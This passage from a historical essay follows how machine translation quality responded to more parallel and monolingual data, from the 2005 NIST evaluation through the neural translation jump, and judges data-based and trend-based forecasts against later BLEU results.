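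λ₁h₁(e,f) + λ₂h₂(e,f) + … + λₘhₘ(e,f).

Each h is one measure of how good the translation is. The language model supplies one, the phrase probabilities supply others, and further terms control the number of words and how far phrases move. The λs are weights, which researchers set by repeatedly translating a few hundred sentences and keeping the weights that gave the best score. Translation quality therefore depended on several things besides the parallel text.

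### The 2005 evaluation

NIST (2005) set out the rules in an evaluation plan dated 4 May. Each group would receive 100 news stories in Arabic, 100 in Chinese or both, and have four days to return English translations. Of the two tracks, Large Data allowed only the parallel text and bilingual dictionaries that the LDC distributed, and Unlimited Data allowed any publicly available material. All data had to date from before 1 December 2004.

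The official results, which NIST (2005) released on 1 August, are below in BLEU points.

| Entrant | Arabic, LDC parallel text | Arabic, any public data | Chinese, LDC parallel text | Chinese, any public data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 51.31 | 51.37 | 35.31 | 35.16 |
| ISI (University of Southern California) | 46.57 | – | 30.73 | – |
| IBM | 46.46 | – | 25.71 | – |
| University of Maryland | 44.97 | – | 30.00 | – |
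| Johns Hopkins and Cambridge | 43.48 | – | 28.27 | – |
| University of Edinburgh | 39.70 | – | 25.13 | – |
| RWTH Aachen | – | – | 29.31 | – |
| ITC-irst, Italy | – | – | 24.45 | – |
| National Research Council of Canada | – | – | 23.23 | – |
| NTT, Japan | – | – | 23.21 | – |
| ATR, Japan | – | – | 18.22 | – |
| Systran | 10.79 | – | 14.71 | – |
| Saarland University | – | – | 13.10 | – |
| MITRE | 7.72 | – | 5.42 | – |
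| Fitchburg State College | 0.37 | – | – | – |
| Sakhr Software | – | 34.03 | – | – |
| US Army Research Laboratory | – | 22.57 | – | – |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | – | – | – | 12.93 |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | – | – | – | 7.97 |

NIST listed a company called Linear B separately because people who knew no Arabic had improved its system's English translations by choosing among phrases the system offered. Linear B scored 43.00, lower than five of the fully automatic systems.

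Systran, a serious rival to Candide twelve years earlier, was now about 40 BLEU points behind Google in Arabic. BLEU probably exaggerates the gap, because the statistical groups tuned their weights to raise this score and rule-based systems had no such step. NIST warned that no single measure captured every aspect of a system's performance, and that companies had generally entered research systems, not their commercial products.

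Chinese scores were much lower than Arabic ones even though the LDC collected nearly twice as much parallel text for Chinese. Part of the difference comes from the tests, but Chinese was still behind when scores were compared with Och's estimates for human translators. Google reached 81% of the human score in Arabic and 64% in Chinese.

### What gave Google its lead

Google was the only entrant in both tracks, so only its scores allow a direct comparison between them. When it was allowed to use any public parallel text, it scored 0.06 points higher in Arabic and 0.15 points lower in Chinese. Both differences are far smaller than the point or so needed for a BLEU difference to be meaningful. In the track where everyone had access to the same LDC parallel text, Google beat the runner-up, ISI, by 4.74 points in Arabic and 4.58 in Chinese, so a private collection of translations can't explain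 its win.

More parallel text may still have been useful. NIST did not report how much Google had added for the open track, and it may have been very little.

Entrants may still have differed in the monolingual text they used. In the first track, the evaluation plan limited only bilingual resources to LDC data, although the short description in NIST's results seems to apply that limit to all data. A group in either track could therefore train its language model on English from the web, provided the text was public before the cut-off. The results don't include the size of anyone's language model, so we can't tell from them how much of the lead came from differences in monolingual text.

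That August, Och (2005), by then at Google, wrote in *The machines do the translating* that the company's computing infrastructure made it easy to run many experiments and "work with huge data sets". Huge datasets may well mean more English text. But running many experiments would also help a group find better settings and methods with the same data, and we can't separate the two effects using NIST's scores or Och's post.

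The new LDC collections were open to every entrant, so a forecaster who watched only parallel text could at most have predicted a general rise in performance. The biggest difference between the top two systems did not come from these collections.

Google put an Arabic–English translator online in the spring of 2006. *Statistical machine translation live* (Och, 2006) reports that the company trained its statistical systems on billions of words of monolingual and parallel text, and that the Arabic–English system worked better on news than on novels. Most of the best commercial systems were still rule-based at the time.

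### Where Edinburgh's points came from

Koehn, Axelrod and colleagues (2005), in *Edinburgh System Description for the 2005 NIST MT Evaluation*, accounted for their progress in more detail. Their group was new, and it spent two months improving a system that Koehn had built at MIT for the 2004 evaluation. On a development set made from most of the 2002 test, the Arabic system gained 6 points:

- **Parallel text: 2 points.** The old system had learned from news and half of the UN corpus. The group added the other half.
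- **Monolingual text: 2 points.** The old language model had used only the English side of the parallel text. The new one used 800 million words, mostly from an archive of English news. The group had more text than that, but its computers couldn't handle it.
- **Small fixes: 2 points.** These included dropping words the system could not translate and changing British-style dates into American ones.

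The second half of the UN corpus thus helped about as much as a collection of minor repairs. It was also no longer new, since the group says it used the same training data as the year before. Through an oversight, the group never received the expanded collection for 2005, and its system could not translate some names in the test because they did not occur in the older text. So even in the LDC track, groups did not all train on the same parallel text.

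The gains were less consistent on other tests.

| Test | 2004 system | 2005 system |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic, 2002 (development set) | 34.4 | 40.4 |
| Arabic, 2004 | 34.1 | 34.3 |
| Arabic, 2005 | 35.6 | 40.5 |
| Chinese, 2002 (part) | 26.1 | 27.2 |
| Chinese, 2004 | 27.1 | 28.1 |
| Chinese, 2005 | 24.3 | 25.1 |

The 40.5 belongs to an alternative version that Edinburgh also submitted. Its official entry scored 39.7.

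The Arabic score on the 2004 test barely changed because the weights made the translations too short, which BLEU penalizes. The group had set the weights on only 300 sentences from 2002. When it adjusted the length on the 2004 test itself, the score was 37.7. That figure is somewhat inflated, since the group had seen the answers, but it suggests that the short translations had hidden most of the missing gain. For Chinese, a larger language model and better handling of numbers added only about a point.

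A forecaster could take a rough learning curve from this. Adding the second half of the UN corpus gained the Arabic system 2 points, though it less than doubled the system's parallel text, which already included news. That implies at least 2 points per doubling on this development set. But the estimate rests on one measurement, and a poor choice of weights could hide a gain of that size on another test.

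The value of UN text also depends on the subject being translated. NIST tested systems on news, whereas the UN corpus consists of official documents. *Large-scale multiple language translation accelerator at the United Nations* (Pouliquen, Elizalde and colleagues, 2013) describes a system trained only on UN documents, which translated new UN documents better than Google's general translator did. It scored 44.10 from English into Arabic, compared with Google's 33.74, and 61.81 from English into Spanish, compared with 53.39. Like the Canadian government, the UN was late to benefit from its own translations. Its translators, not its managers, had pushed for the system, and another UN agency had to lend them the technology.

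### Lead times, and the view from 2001

| Text | On computer from | Researchers could use it | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN, English–French–Spanish | 1988 | 1994 | No regular shared test until 2001 |
| UN, Arabic–English | 1988 | By 2004 for some groups, 2013 for everyone | 2 points at Edinburgh, 2005 |
| Europarl | 1996 | 2001 | 110 systems, 2005 |

The lead time for the UN's Arabic text depends heavily on the starting point. It is eleven years from the first delivery to the LDC, and about a year from the first training run that can be dated. The text was not generally released until eight years after the gain. Europarl's lead time is clearer, at four years, although the 2005 systems also needed phrase-based methods that were not yet standard when the corpus came out.

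In 2001, a forecaster had almost no past results to extrapolate from. NIST was holding its first evaluation, BLEU was new, and DARPA's ratings from the early 1990s used a different measure. Those results supported only a forecast that translation would keep improving slowly.

Someone tracking data was better placed, since they could have known that DARPA was paying for Arabic and Chinese text, that the UN had promised its archives, that Hong Kong's records were on their way to researchers, and that both Europarl and a free toolkit were available. They could reasonably have predicted that within a few years statistical systems would lead in Arabic and Chinese and would exist for most pairs of EU languages, both of which had happened by 2005.

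Researchers could not predict the size of the gain. The Johns Hopkins workshop had plotted learning curves for perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but the participants disagreed about how useful that measure was. Germann had measured how much of a new text a corpus of a given size would cover. With 24,000 words of Tamil, half the words in new text had occurred fewer than five times in the corpus, and with 100,000 words a third had. Such figures can be used to predict that a system will be poor, and Germann's own output was close to unreadable at the smaller size, but they can't be converted into BLEU points.

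A list of datasets would not have helped anyone foresee Google's win either, because Google beat its rivals by more than 4 points using the same LDC parallel text. By September 2005 there were enough measurements for Och to attempt both kinds of forecast in one talk.

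## 2005 to 2012: two forecasts from one talk, and what followed

### Two slides

On 12 September 2005, six weeks after NIST released its results, Och gave his tutorial at a machine translation conference in Phuket, Thailand. One chart showed the Arabic and Chinese scores from the 2002 to 2005 NIST evaluations, with a straight line through each set. This was the simplest form of trend extrapolation, although the chart ended in 2005 and did not give the slope of either line.

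The lines were based on weak data. Each had only four data points, the first of which Och marked as an estimate, and NIST used a new test every year. Edinburgh's unchanged 2004 system scored almost 3 points lower in Chinese on one year's test than on the previous year's, so the lines partly reflected how hard each test was.

Other slides showed how the Arabic–English system's score rose as Och trained its language model on more English, from 75 million words to 18 billion, roughly doubling the amount at each step. Doubling the news text added about 0.5 BLEU points, and doubling the parallel text added 2.5. He then estimated that quadrupling both, to 600 million words of parallel text and 150 billion words of English news, would raise the Arabic score from 53 to 59, which he wrote as 53 + 3 + 3.

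Four times as much data is two doublings, so his rule gives 5 points for the parallel text and 1 for the English. The total of 59 is right, but the split is wrong. The amount of English doesn't fit either, because four times 18 billion is 72 billion. Reaching 150 billion would take about three doublings and add 1.5 points, for a total of 59.5.

The split affects which data are worth watching. In the slide's version, half of the gain would come from plentiful English text, while under the doubling rule five of the six points would depend on scarce parallel text.

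The starting point of 53 was also higher than Google's score of 51.4 in the official evaluation. Och's last measurement included a language model trained on 219 billion words of web text, which may explain some of the difference.

### Where the lines would have led

The table shows when scores rising at different constant rates from the best 2005 results, 51 for Arabic and 35 for Chinese, would reach Och's estimates for human translators.

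| Rise per year | Arabic reaches 63 | Chinese reaches 55 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2011 | 2015 |
| 3 points | 2009 | 2012 |
| 4 points | 2008 | 2010 |

To stay below the human estimate through 2012, the Arabic line had to rise by less than 1.7 points a year and the Chinese line by less than 2.9. Reaching that estimate would not necessarily have meant that machines translated as well as people, because BLEU is a weak measure at that level.

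The doubling rule could lead to a similar score. Och's closing list of likely sources of progress included more than a trillion words of monolingual text and more than a billion words of bilingual text. If both amounts had been available for Arabic, and the English text had been as useful as news, the rule would have given 53 + 6.8 + 2.9, or 62.7. The rule linked such a score to an amount of data but, unlike the trend line, did not give a date.

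### Testing the doubling rule

Och's figures came from one company's system and one pair of languages. Many researchers believed that each doubling of the data adds a constant number of points, but most of the published evidence was small-scale. Turchi, Goutte and Cristianini (2012), in *Learning Machine Translation from In-domain and Out-of-domain Data*, tested this belief on two of the largest parallel collections then available. Turchi and Cristianini had already found this pattern in 2008, using Spanish and English debates from Europarl.

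The French–English collection had 18.3 million sentence pairs, which software had gathered from the bilingual websites of the Canadian government, the European Union, the UN and other organisations. About 13% of the pairs were mismatched. The Chinese–English collection had 5 million sentence pairs, all from the UN.

The researchers drew random samples of different sizes from each collection, trained a phrase-based system on every sample and averaged the scores at each size. For Chinese, they started with about 10,000 sentence pairs and doubled the amount until they reached the full collection. They drew ten samples at each size below the full one, which made 91 systems. These translated more than three million test sentences.

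Each system translated some text from the same source as its training data and some from elsewhere. The scores lay almost exactly on straight lines when plotted against the number of doublings.

| Training text | Test text | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| French–English, official websites | Same websites | 1.5 |
| French–English, official websites | European Medicines Agency documents | 1.1 |
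| French–English, official websites | News | 0.6 |
| Chinese–English, UN | UN | 2.1 |
| Chinese–English, UN | Hong Kong debates, news, NIST's 2008 test | 0.6 |

The rule held for training sets of up to nearly 20 million sentence pairs, but the number of points gained per doubling depended heavily on how closely the training text resembled the test. Doubling the UN text added more than three times as many points on UN documents as on news. The medical documents did better than the news because their sentences were short and repetitive.

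Turchi and colleagues then varied the two kinds of text separately, training the translation model on one amount of French–English data and the language model on another. They fitted the formula

BLEU = α(LM) × log₂(English text) + α(TM) × log₂(parallel text) + a small remainder,

where each α is the gain from doubling that kind of text. Parallel text gave 1.2 to 1.8 points per doubling, depending on the test, and English text 1.0 to 1.3. The advantage of parallel text was therefore about 30%, where Och had found a ratio of five to one.

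As a check, they added 10 million English sentences to a language model trained on about 5 million. The formula predicted a gain of 1.54 points on the 2009 news test, and the system gained 1.79. On the 2011 news test it gained 1.38.

One likely reason for the disagreement with Och is that his language model already had billions of words, while theirs started with far fewer. Some later curves also suggest that the gain per doubling is only roughly constant. *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation* (Khayrallah and Koehn, 2018) plots scores for eleven amounts of parallel text, each twice the last. The phrase-based system gained 1.4 points per doubling over the first five doublings and 1.0 over the last five. With a big language model added, it gained 1.2 and 0.5, and only 0.3 from the final doubling.

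A system can therefore learn from a large amount of English much of what it would learn from extra parallel text. Adding the two gains, as Och did, probably overstates the total when both kinds of text grow at once.

### Two trillion words of English

Google had more English text than anyone else, and the obstacle was processing it. A language model of this period was a table of word sequences and how often each occurred. Och reported that the table for 200 billion words had 45.6 billion different five-word sequences and took up 1.5 terabytes. Two thirds of the sequences occurred only once, and deleting the rare ones seemed to make translation slightly worse.

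Many perfectly good sequences never occur even in a table of that size, and a model can't simply give them a probability of zero. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, dealt with this by a method they called Stupid Backoff. Suppose the model has to score "kettle" after "the green":

1. It looks up how often "the green kettle" occurs and divides by the count for "the green".
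2. If "the green kettle" never occurs, it drops the first word and does the same for "green kettle" and "green". If "green" occurs 5,000 times and "green kettle" 10 times, the result is 0.002.
3. It multiplies by a penalty for having used a shorter sequence. With a penalty factor of 0.4, the score is 0.0008.

Earlier methods adjusted all the counts so that the probabilities of the possible next words added up to 1. Stupid Backoff skips that adjustment, so its scores are not true probabilities, but many machines can compute them in parallel from plain counts. Using this method and a system for distributing the work, the group trained models on up to 2 trillion words and punctuation marks. The models contained up to 300 billion sequences. Fourteen years earlier, Wilks had thought sequences of more than three words impractical.

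The gains were small. Brants and colleagues found that each doubling of news text added about 0.5 points, as Och had said, but each doubling of general web text added only about 0.15. Going from 219 billion to 2 trillion words is 3.2 doublings, which would add 1.6 points at the rate for news and about 0.5 at the rate for web text.

Och's list had included more than a trillion words of monolingual text, and Google had that much within two years. Competitors got some of the data too, because in 2006 the LDC released Google's counts of word sequences from about a trillion words of public web pages, as the patent application by Brants and colleagues notes. SRI International, an American research institute, used web counts on that scale for *Reranking Machine Translation Hypotheses With Structured and Web-based Language Models*. Together with two grammar-based models, the counts added up to 1.6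 points on tests from 2006 and 2007.

So the lead time was short, and a forecaster could have correctly predicted how much data would arrive and when. But anyone who applied the rate for news to web text would have expected about three times the gain that Google's measurements implied.

Parallel text from the web had a similar effect. Turchi and colleagues cite a 2010 Google project that mined the web for translated documents and added more than 4.8 billion words to French and Spanish collections about as large as the ones they used. Scores on a news test rose by less than 2 points. If the starting collection had about 480 million words, the new text amounted to roughly three and a half doublings. At 0.6 points per doubling, the learning curve for news gives a gain of 2.1 points, so anyone using it would have expected a modest improvement even from that much text.

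### Diminishing returns, and when a jump is still possible

A constant gain per doubling is a logarithmic law. If D is the amount of data, the score is

score = a + b × log₂(D),

where b is the gain per doubling. Adding a further amount ΔD raises the score by b × log₂(1 + ΔD/D), so the effect depends on how large the addition is compared with what the system already has. At Och's rate of 2.5 points per doubling, three equal additions of parallel text would have these effects:

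| Parallel text before | Parallel text after | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million words | 300 million | 2.5 points |
| 300 million | 450 million | 1.5 points |
| 450 million | 600 million | 1.0 point |

Each addition of training data costs as much to collect as the last but improves translation less. Turchi and colleagues' Chinese system is an extreme example. Trained on UN text, it translated Hong Kong's parliamentary debates much worse than UN documents. They calculated that with UN text alone, it would need close to 180 billion sentence pairs to translate the debates as well as it translated UN documents after training on 10,000.

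The same formula explains why the two forecasters often agree. If the amount of data grows by a constant percentage each year, the number of doublings per year is constant, and scores rise in a straight line. If data double every two years and each doubling adds 2.5 points, scores rise by 1.25 points a year. Someone extending the old trend would predict this correctly without knowing anything about the data. Watching the data improves the forecast only when their growth speeds up or slows down.

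A jump is possible when the new text is many times larger than the old. At Och's rate, adding 100 million words to Arabic's 150 million would raise the score by 1.8 points. Adding them to a language with a million words would multiply its data by 101, or 6.7 doublings, and raise the score by almost 17 points. By 2005 Arabic and Chinese already had too much text for a single new collection to produce such a jump, but most of the world's languages did not.

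A smaller collection can also produce a jump if it closely matches the text to be translated. The Hong Kong example suggests that a few thousand sentence pairs from the right source could help more than millions from the wrong one. It doesn't prove this, because UN documents are also very uniform and so probably easier to translate than debates.

Both cases assume that the method stays the same. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) still describes the fixed gain per doubling as a well-known property of statistical systems, but neural systems later turned out to have a much steeper curve, which no learning curve measured on statistical systems could have revealed.

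### The yearly tests of 2006 and 2008

NIST (2006) made its next evaluation broader. Besides news stories, the test now contained posts from online newsgroups and transcripts of television programmes, and scores fell. Google's Arabic system scored 42.8 overall and 48.1 on the news stories. NIST (2008) tested on news and web forums. The best available comparison with 2005 therefore uses only the news part of each test, and even that consists of different stories each time. These are Google's scores:

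| | 2005 | 2006 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic, LDC data only | 51.3 | 48.1 | 51.6 |
| Arabic, any public data | 51.4 | 50.3 | 53.9 |
| Chinese, LDC data only | 35.3 | 34.7 | 34.9 |
| Chinese, any public data | 35.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 |

With any public data allowed, Arabic scores rose by 2.5 points in three years and Chinese scores by 1.9. This is much slower than the pace needed to reach the human estimate by 2012, although harder stories in the later tests could hide some of the progress.

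The gap between the two tracks also grew. Outside data had made no measurable difference in 2005 but added 2.2 points in Arabic news in both 2006 and 2008. In 2005 the restriction to LDC data covered only parallel text, and entrants could apparently use English from the web in either track, but in 2006 it covered all training data. The rule change suggests that Google's extra English accounted for much of the 2.2 points, though extra parallel text may have contributed.

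In 2006 Google also entered a system that used data unavailable to the public. The extra data raised its overall score by 0.3 points in Arabic and 1.2 in Chinese, a small advantage.

Google's lead over systems with the same LDC data had almost disappeared by 2008. In Arabic it fell from 4.7 points in 2005 to 0.3, and a joint entry by IBM and the University of Maryland came second. In Chinese, Google came fourth, in a group of four systems that NIST could not reliably separate.

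### The fixed test

In 2008, NIST introduced a better way to measure progress. Groups that agreed to strict rules received a second set of texts, translated them, returned the results and deleted every copy, so that NIST could reuse the same texts in later years. The set had 135 Arabic documents and 122 Chinese ones, all from news agencies and the web.

NIST's *Official Release of Results* (2012) gives the score history of every group that took part in 2012 and at least once before. NIST rescored the 2008 translations with its newer scoring program, so the scores are comparable. The last column below shows the result of extending a straight line through each group's 2008 and 2009 scores.

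| Group | 2008 | 2009 | 2012 | 2012 on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Arabic** | | | | |
| BBN Technologies, USA | 41.86* | 43.79 | 49.51 | 49.58 |
| ISI, USA | 40.30* | 42.96 | 45.51 | 50.94 |
| University of Le Mans, France | 41.05 | – | 46.39 | – |
| University of Edinburgh, UK | – | 40.56 | 43.95 | – |
| Tubitak, Turkey | – | 38.16 | 44.49 | – |
| University of Amsterdam, Netherlands | – | 28.24 | 46.38 | – |
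| **Chinese** | | | | |
| BBN Technologies, USA | 30.55* | 31.53 | 32.92 | 34.47 |
| ISI, USA | 29.90* | 32.25 | 31.85 | 39.30 |
| National Research Council, Canada | 24.80 | 28.11 | 33.72 | 38.04 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | – | 26.96 | 28.96 | – |
| Harbin Institute of Technology, China | – | 24.37 | 26.05 | – |

Asterisks mark entries that merged the output of several translation systems, which usually raises the score. The same groups' 2009 and 2012 entries have no asterisk, so the table probably understates their progress since 2008.

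The highest Arabic score in the table rose by 7.7 points in four years, or 1.9 a year, and the highest Chinese score by 3.2, or 0.8 a year. The line through BBN's first two Arabic scores missed the third by less than a tenth of a point, but this was partly luck, because its errors on news and web text cancelled out. The line gave 57.4 on news, where BBN scored 53.8, and 40.1 on web text, where BBN scored 43.7. The other four lines were all too high, by about 1.5 to 7.5 points.

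Two scores are too few to extrapolate from reliably, and the failures mostly show how poorly one year's gain predicts the next three. Amsterdam's system gained 18 points by catching up rather than by making a jump, and it still scored lower than BBN's in 2012.

A fixed test can show whether a particular group's system improved, because the texts, the reference translations and the scoring program stay the same, but it can't show why. All the entries in the table belonged to the category with restricted training data, so they provide little evidence about the effect of web-scale text. We also can't work out from the scores how much of each group's improvement came from new data and how much from new methods. NIST warned that problems with processing older tests might make comparisons between groups less meaningful. The series begins in 2008, three years after Och's talk, and Google did not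 take part in 2012.

### Scoring the two forecasts

The trend lines implied that scores would rise steadily, without a jump. This was roughly right for Arabic and Chinese. The result furthest above its trend line was BBN's on Arabic web text, which was 3.6 points above by 2012. That line was based on only two scores, so this is weak evidence of a jump.

The lines were less accurate on size and date. If Arabic scores had kept rising from 51 at the fixed test's rate of 1.9 points a year, they would have reached the human estimate of 63 in 2011. At the pace of Google's news scores, they would have taken until about 2020. Chinese scores, rising at the fixed test's rate of 0.8 points a year, would have reached the estimated human level around 2030. Any line much steeper than about 2 points a year for Arabic, or 1 for Chinese, was therefore too optimistic.

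The forecast of 59 points is harder to judge because it assumed 150 billion words of English and 600 million words of parallel text. Google soon had far more English than that, though most of it was general web text rather than news. The 600 million words of parallel text were about four times what the LDC distributed for Arabic in 2005, and NIST's results don't include how much Google used. Google's best result on Arabic news in 2008 was 53.9. We can't tell whether the forecast was wrong or Google never had the required amount of data.

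The rule behind the forecast can be tested, however, and it was right that scores would rise by a roughly constant amount per doubling of data. But Och's 3 points for doubling both kinds of text were more than Turchi and colleagues found even when training and test text came from the same source, and five times the 0.6 points they found when they trained on official documents and tested on news. The kind of text added mattered more than the exact number of words. At 0.6 points per doubling, four times as much data would have raised the Arabic score from 53 to 54.2.

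Neither forecast therefore met all three criteria. The trend lines had dates but probably rose too fast, and the data-tracking forecast had a size but no date. In this period, the data-tracking forecast was most useful for ruling out large gains. From 2007 on, a forecaster who knew the measured rates could have predicted that another trillion words of web English would hardly change the scores, and that no likely collection of data would produce a jump in Arabic or Chinese translation with the existing methods.

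By 2012 a jump was more likely in languages other than Arabic and Chinese. That year NIST tested translation into English from five languages, using versions of the same 143 documents. On the documents originally written in English, the best systems scored 41.3 from Arabic, 31.6 from Chinese, 26.7 from Farsi, 23.7 from Dari and 11.2 from Korean. Arabic and Chinese are official UN languages and had been the focus of DARPA's collecting, and the other three had neither advantage. Data can't explain the whole gap, because fewer groups entered for those three and Korean grammar is very different from English grammar. But a large new collection could multiply the parallel text for these three languages many times over, and that could produce a jump if they were still low on the learning curve.

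## 2014 to 2018: the neural jump, on text that was already there

In 2013 the best systems were still statistical, and extra text was adding little to their scores. By 2016 neural networks were winning many of the language pairs at WMT, the yearly translation contest, and Google had built one for its translation service. These networks learned mostly from parallel text that contestants had been using for years, so this period is the hardest to explain by tracking new data.

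### How a neural network translates

Statistical systems had separate parts for matching phrases and for producing fluent English. A neural translator is one network with two halves, an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, describe how it works:

1. The encoder turns each source word into a vector, here a list of about a thousand numbers, which depends on the word and on the words around it.
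2. Before each new output word, the network calculates a score s for every source word. This step is known as attention.
3. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The weight of word t is e^(sₜ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ)).
4. It averages the source vectors using these weights. From that average and the words produced so far, it calculates a probability for every word in its vocabulary.
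5. It keeps several of the best partial translations, extends each by a word, and repeats until they are complete.

Suppose the network is translating "das blaue Haus" and has produced "the blue". If the scores for the three German words are 0, 1 and 3, their weights are 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. The weighted average then comes mostly from "Haus", so "house" becomes the likely next word.

The probability of a whole translation is the product of these steps:

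p(e|f) = p(e₁|f) × p(e₂|e₁, f) × p(e₃|e₁, e₂, f) × …

Training gradually adjusts the network's numbers to make the human translations in the parallel text more probable. The decoder also acts as a language model, since the probability of each word depends on the earlier words in the translation. Unlike a phrase table, the network can give words with similar meanings similar vectors, so what it learns about one helps it translate the others.

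### Where the text came from

Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, trained a network on 12 million English–French sentence pairs from that year's WMT data. They chose this subset partly because it was public and came with a phrase-based system's output for comparison. Their network had no attention, so the encoder had to fit each sentence into 8,000 numbers.

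*Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) lists the contest's full English–French collection, which had 61 million French words from Europarl, 5.5 million from news commentary, 421 million from the UN, and 780 million and 90 million from two web crawls. Denkowski, Hanneman and Lavie (2012), in *The CMU-Avenue French-English Translation System*, already had Europarl, the news commentary, the UN documents and Giga-FrEn, a 2009 collection of more than 22 million sentence pairs from bilingual websites. If the larger crawl is Giga-FrEn, as its size suggests, about 93% of the words were available by 2012.

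Denkowski and colleagues also measured how much such text improved a statistical system. Nearly doubling the number of sentence pairs, from 14 million to 27 million, added 0.7 BLEU points.

For German and English, the contest supplied 4.2 million sentence pairs in both 2015 and 2016, when neural systems overtook the others. Czech is an exception, because a new edition of its main corpus brought the 2016 total to 52 million pairs. Google's private collections were 100 to 1,000 times as large as the contest's, but Google had been training on very large collections since at least 2006.

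### The size of the gain

The first neural results were not a jump. Sutskever and colleagues scored 34.8 on the 2014 English–French test with five networks combined, beating the phrase-based system they compared it with (33.3) but not the best contest entry (37.0). *Montreal Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT'15* (Jean, Firat and colleagues, 2015) described neural results in the 2015 contest as comparable to the best on a few tasks. On that year's English–German test, the Montreal system scored 22.4, two points less than a statistical system from Edinburgh that used grammatical structure.

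A year later the neural systems were ahead. The table shows the older scores and the 2016 neural scores on the same tests. The German scores come from *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) and the same group's contest paper, *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* (2016).

| Test | Statistical system | Neural system, 2016 | Gain |
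|---|---|---|---|
| English–French, 2014 | 37.0 (2014) | 41.2 (Google) | 4.2 in two years |
| English–German, 2015 | 24.4 (2015) | 28.1 (Edinburgh) | 3.7 in one year |
| German–English, 2015 | 29.3 (2015) | 32.1 (Edinburgh) | 2.8 in one year |

The nearest thing to an earlier trend is NIST's fixed test, on which the best scores rose by 1.9 points a year for Arabic and 0.8 for Chinese between 2008 and 2012. At those rates, the one-year English–German gain would have taken from two to more than four years. The French gain would have taken about two years at the Arabic rate, so a jump in French is doubtful by BLEU alone.

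Human ratings are stronger evidence. In the 2016 contest, Edinburgh entered neural systems in eight translation directions, and judges ranked them first or joint first in five. Google asked people fluent in both languages to rate 500 sentences per direction from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The last column shows how much of the gap between Google's old system and human translators its neural system closed.

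| Direction | Phrase-based | Neural | Human | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% |
| English–French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% |
| English–Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% |
| Spanish–English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% |
| French–English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% |
| Chinese–English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |

These were isolated, fairly simple sentences from Wikipedia and news sites. Nobody had rated earlier systems this way, so the gain can't be compared with an earlier trend. Still, phrase-based systems are unlikely to have been closing more than half the remaining gap every year or two.

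BLEU seems to have understated the change. On the contest's English–French test, a gain of 3.4 BLEU points came with a rise in human ratings from 3.87 to 4.46, while human translations were rated 4.82. Google then tuned its networks to raise BLEU, which added another 0.8 points but did not raise the human ratings.

### Learning curves that cross

In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Philipp Koehn, who had built Europarl, and Rebecca Knowles compared neural and statistical systems trained on different amounts of data. They trained both kinds on 385.7 million English words with their Spanish translations, all from the 2013 contest or earlier, and on a half, a quarter, and so on down to 1/1024 of that text.

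| English words | Neural | Phrase-based |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 1.6 | 16.4 |
| 24.1 million | 25.7 | 24.7 |
| 385.7 million | 31.1 | 28.4 |

The curves cross at about 15 million words. Over the last four doublings of the training data, the neural system gained 1.35 points per doubling and the phrase-based system gained 0.9. With a language model trained on 2 billion extra words, the phrase-based system reached 30.4 on the full data, still below the neural system's score.

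On the smallest sample, the neural system produced fluent Spanish unrelated to the input, turning "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" into a phrase about a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination. *Neural machine translation for low-resource languages* (Östling and Tiedemann, 2017) also found that statistical systems were the better choice for small collections and that a standard neural system failed completely when trained on 70,000 words.

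### Had the data passed a threshold?

Someone who tracks data could use these curves to argue that the new method may have needed a minimum amount of text, and that collections had grown past it. If so, the amount of data determined when the jump came, although no single new corpus stood out.

There was enough text for neural translation to win years before it did. IBM had about 100 million words of Hansard in 1990, and Europarl had just over 20 million per language in 2001. A forecaster who knew that neural translation overtakes statistical translation at 15 million words would have expected it to win in French by 1990 and in German by 2001.

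A higher threshold fits the timing a little better. In *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, Sennrich and Zhang (2019) estimated from the same plot that the neural system needed more than 100 million words, or about 5 million sentences, to overtake a phrase-based system with the big language model. German, with 4.2 million pairs in 2015, was close to that threshold when neural systems took the lead. But the Linguistic Data Consortium had gathered 210 million words for Chinese by the end of DARPA's TIDES programme, a decade earlier, and French had passed the threshold by 2009 at the latest.

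The threshold also moved when researchers improved the method. Sennrich and Zhang trained German–English systems on the text of TED talks in both languages, using between 100,000 and 3.2 million English words. With settings like Koehn and Knowles's, their neural system lost to the phrase-based one even at 3.2 million words. They then changed the settings to suit small collections:

| System, trained on 100,000 words | BLEU |
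|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 15.9 |
| Neural, standard settings | 0.0 |
| + general improvements to the network and its training | 7.2 |
| + vocabulary of 2,000 word pieces, down from 14,000 | 12.1 |
| + smaller training batches | 12.4 |
| + hiding more of the input at random during training | 15.9 |
| + further tuning | 16.6 |

The tuned system scored higher at every size they tried, and also from Korean into English, by 10.4 to 6.6, when trained on 2.3 million words. The languages and tests differ from Koehn and Knowles's, so the two crossing points aren't strictly comparable, but the fall from 15 million words to less than 100,000 in two years is too large for those differences to explain.

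The amount of text needed depended on the method. Large collections made neural translation easier to get working, which probably explains why it succeeded first in well-supplied languages, but they did not determine when it would succeed. Nobody could have known the crossing point beforehand, because researchers measured it only after neural systems had overtaken the older ones.

### Turning monolingual text into parallel text

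Phrase-based systems could use any amount of monolingual text through their language models, but early neural systems learned only from sentence pairs. In 2015 Sennrich and colleagues found a simple way round this, called back-translation. To improve an English–German system:

1. Train a German–English system on the available parallel text.
2. Use it to translate ordinary German sentences into English.
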